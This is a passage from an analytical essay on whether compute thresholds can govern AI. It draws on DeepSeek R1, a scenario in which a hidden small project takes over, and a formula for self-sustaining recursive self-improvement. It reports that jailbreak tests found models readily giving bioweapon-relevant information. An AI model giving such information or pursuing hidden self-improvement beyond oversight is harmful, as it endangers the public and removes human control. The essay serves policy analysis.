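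R1 shows a different weakness of rules that count only FLOP: they barely register a change that adds little compute, even if it adds a lot of ability. The reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero added only about 0.2% to V3's pre-training compute, yet most of R1's mathematical ability came from it. This matters less for the leading labs now that they use far more compute for reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning an existing model on a stronger model's answers still takes little compute.

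Models below the threshold can also need testing. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had tested whether DeepSeek's model would give information about biological weapons that is hard to find elsewhere, and that the model had "absolutely no blocks" against doing so. He did not think early 2025 models were dangerous in this way, but expected that later ones might be. DeepSeek also found R1 easy to misuse in its own jailbreaking tests.

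Compute limits still have some use despite these problems. If the largest runs usually produce new abilities first, a high limit covers the developers most likely to encounter a new danger. Pilz and colleagues argue that oversight of those developers can address the most severe risks for a time, and that governments should use the delay before others catch up to prepare defences. DeepSeek's record suggests that this delay may be only a few months.

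Limits on computing would probably do less to stop new ideas. Half of the innovations on Barnett's list would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100s per developer, which is far stricter than any government has adopted. Sanderson and colleagues similarly conclude that hardware restrictions can slow progress but can't prevent it.

### Could a small project still take over?

The best argument for the basement scenario is that a different kind of AI from today's language models could need far less computing, and this argument doesn't depend on DeepSeek. Byrnes expects this, so he takes the scenario more seriously than most AI safety researchers do. The human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, gives his view some support. If such a method exists, the amount of computing that language models need is irrelevant to the scenario.

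Byrnes answers the common objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable method by pointing to simple inventions that people overlooked for years, such as wheels on suitcases. He accepts that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, and his examples show only that an overlooked method is possible, not that it is likely. V3 can't settle the question, because it is a transformer trained to predict text, like its rivals, and its savings came from making that approach cheaper.

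The scenario also assumes that the system can improve itself quickly without more hardware. A hidden project would depend on this, because buying many more chips would risk giving it away. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it could happen. They call it self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI keeps speeding up its own progress while the number of researchers and the amount of training compute stay fixed. It requires

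a × r × c > 1

where a is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, r is how much each extra point of AI ability adds to research effort, and c is how many points of ability better algorithms add. They measure ability in points on Epoch AI's index.

Cunningham and colleagues set a at 1 because algorithms and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They estimate c at 6.5, so a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points. The condition then becomes r > 0.15, which means each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so the reported gain is about 9% per point, below the 15% required. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high.

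By this calculation, self-sustaining acceleration had not begun. The inputs are very uncertain, though, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is rising, so they don't rule it out in the near future. Even then, a shortage of computing could hold it back, because AI systems doing research need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. A leading lab could run many more such systems than a hidden project. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small technical lead could grow into a large one, but the labs best placed to benefit are those that already have the lead and the chips.

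The argument against small projects also has a weak point. Labs with large budgets have stayed ahead, as that argument implies, but by much less than the difference in spending would suggest. DeepSeek stayed within months of the leaders with perhaps a tenth of their chips. A follower that close can take the lead without a breakthrough if the leaders stop, either because they reach a performance ceiling or because they decide their next model is too dangerous to build.

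Amodei told ChinaTalk that the United States should aim for a two-year lead over China, which might let American developers spend six months making their systems safe. In 2026 the measured lags of the best Chinese models ranged from about two to eight months, so a six-month pause would have used up most or all of the American lead. The more Chinese developers' progress depended on American models, the more slowly they would have closed the gap, since a pause would have deprived them of new ones to copy.
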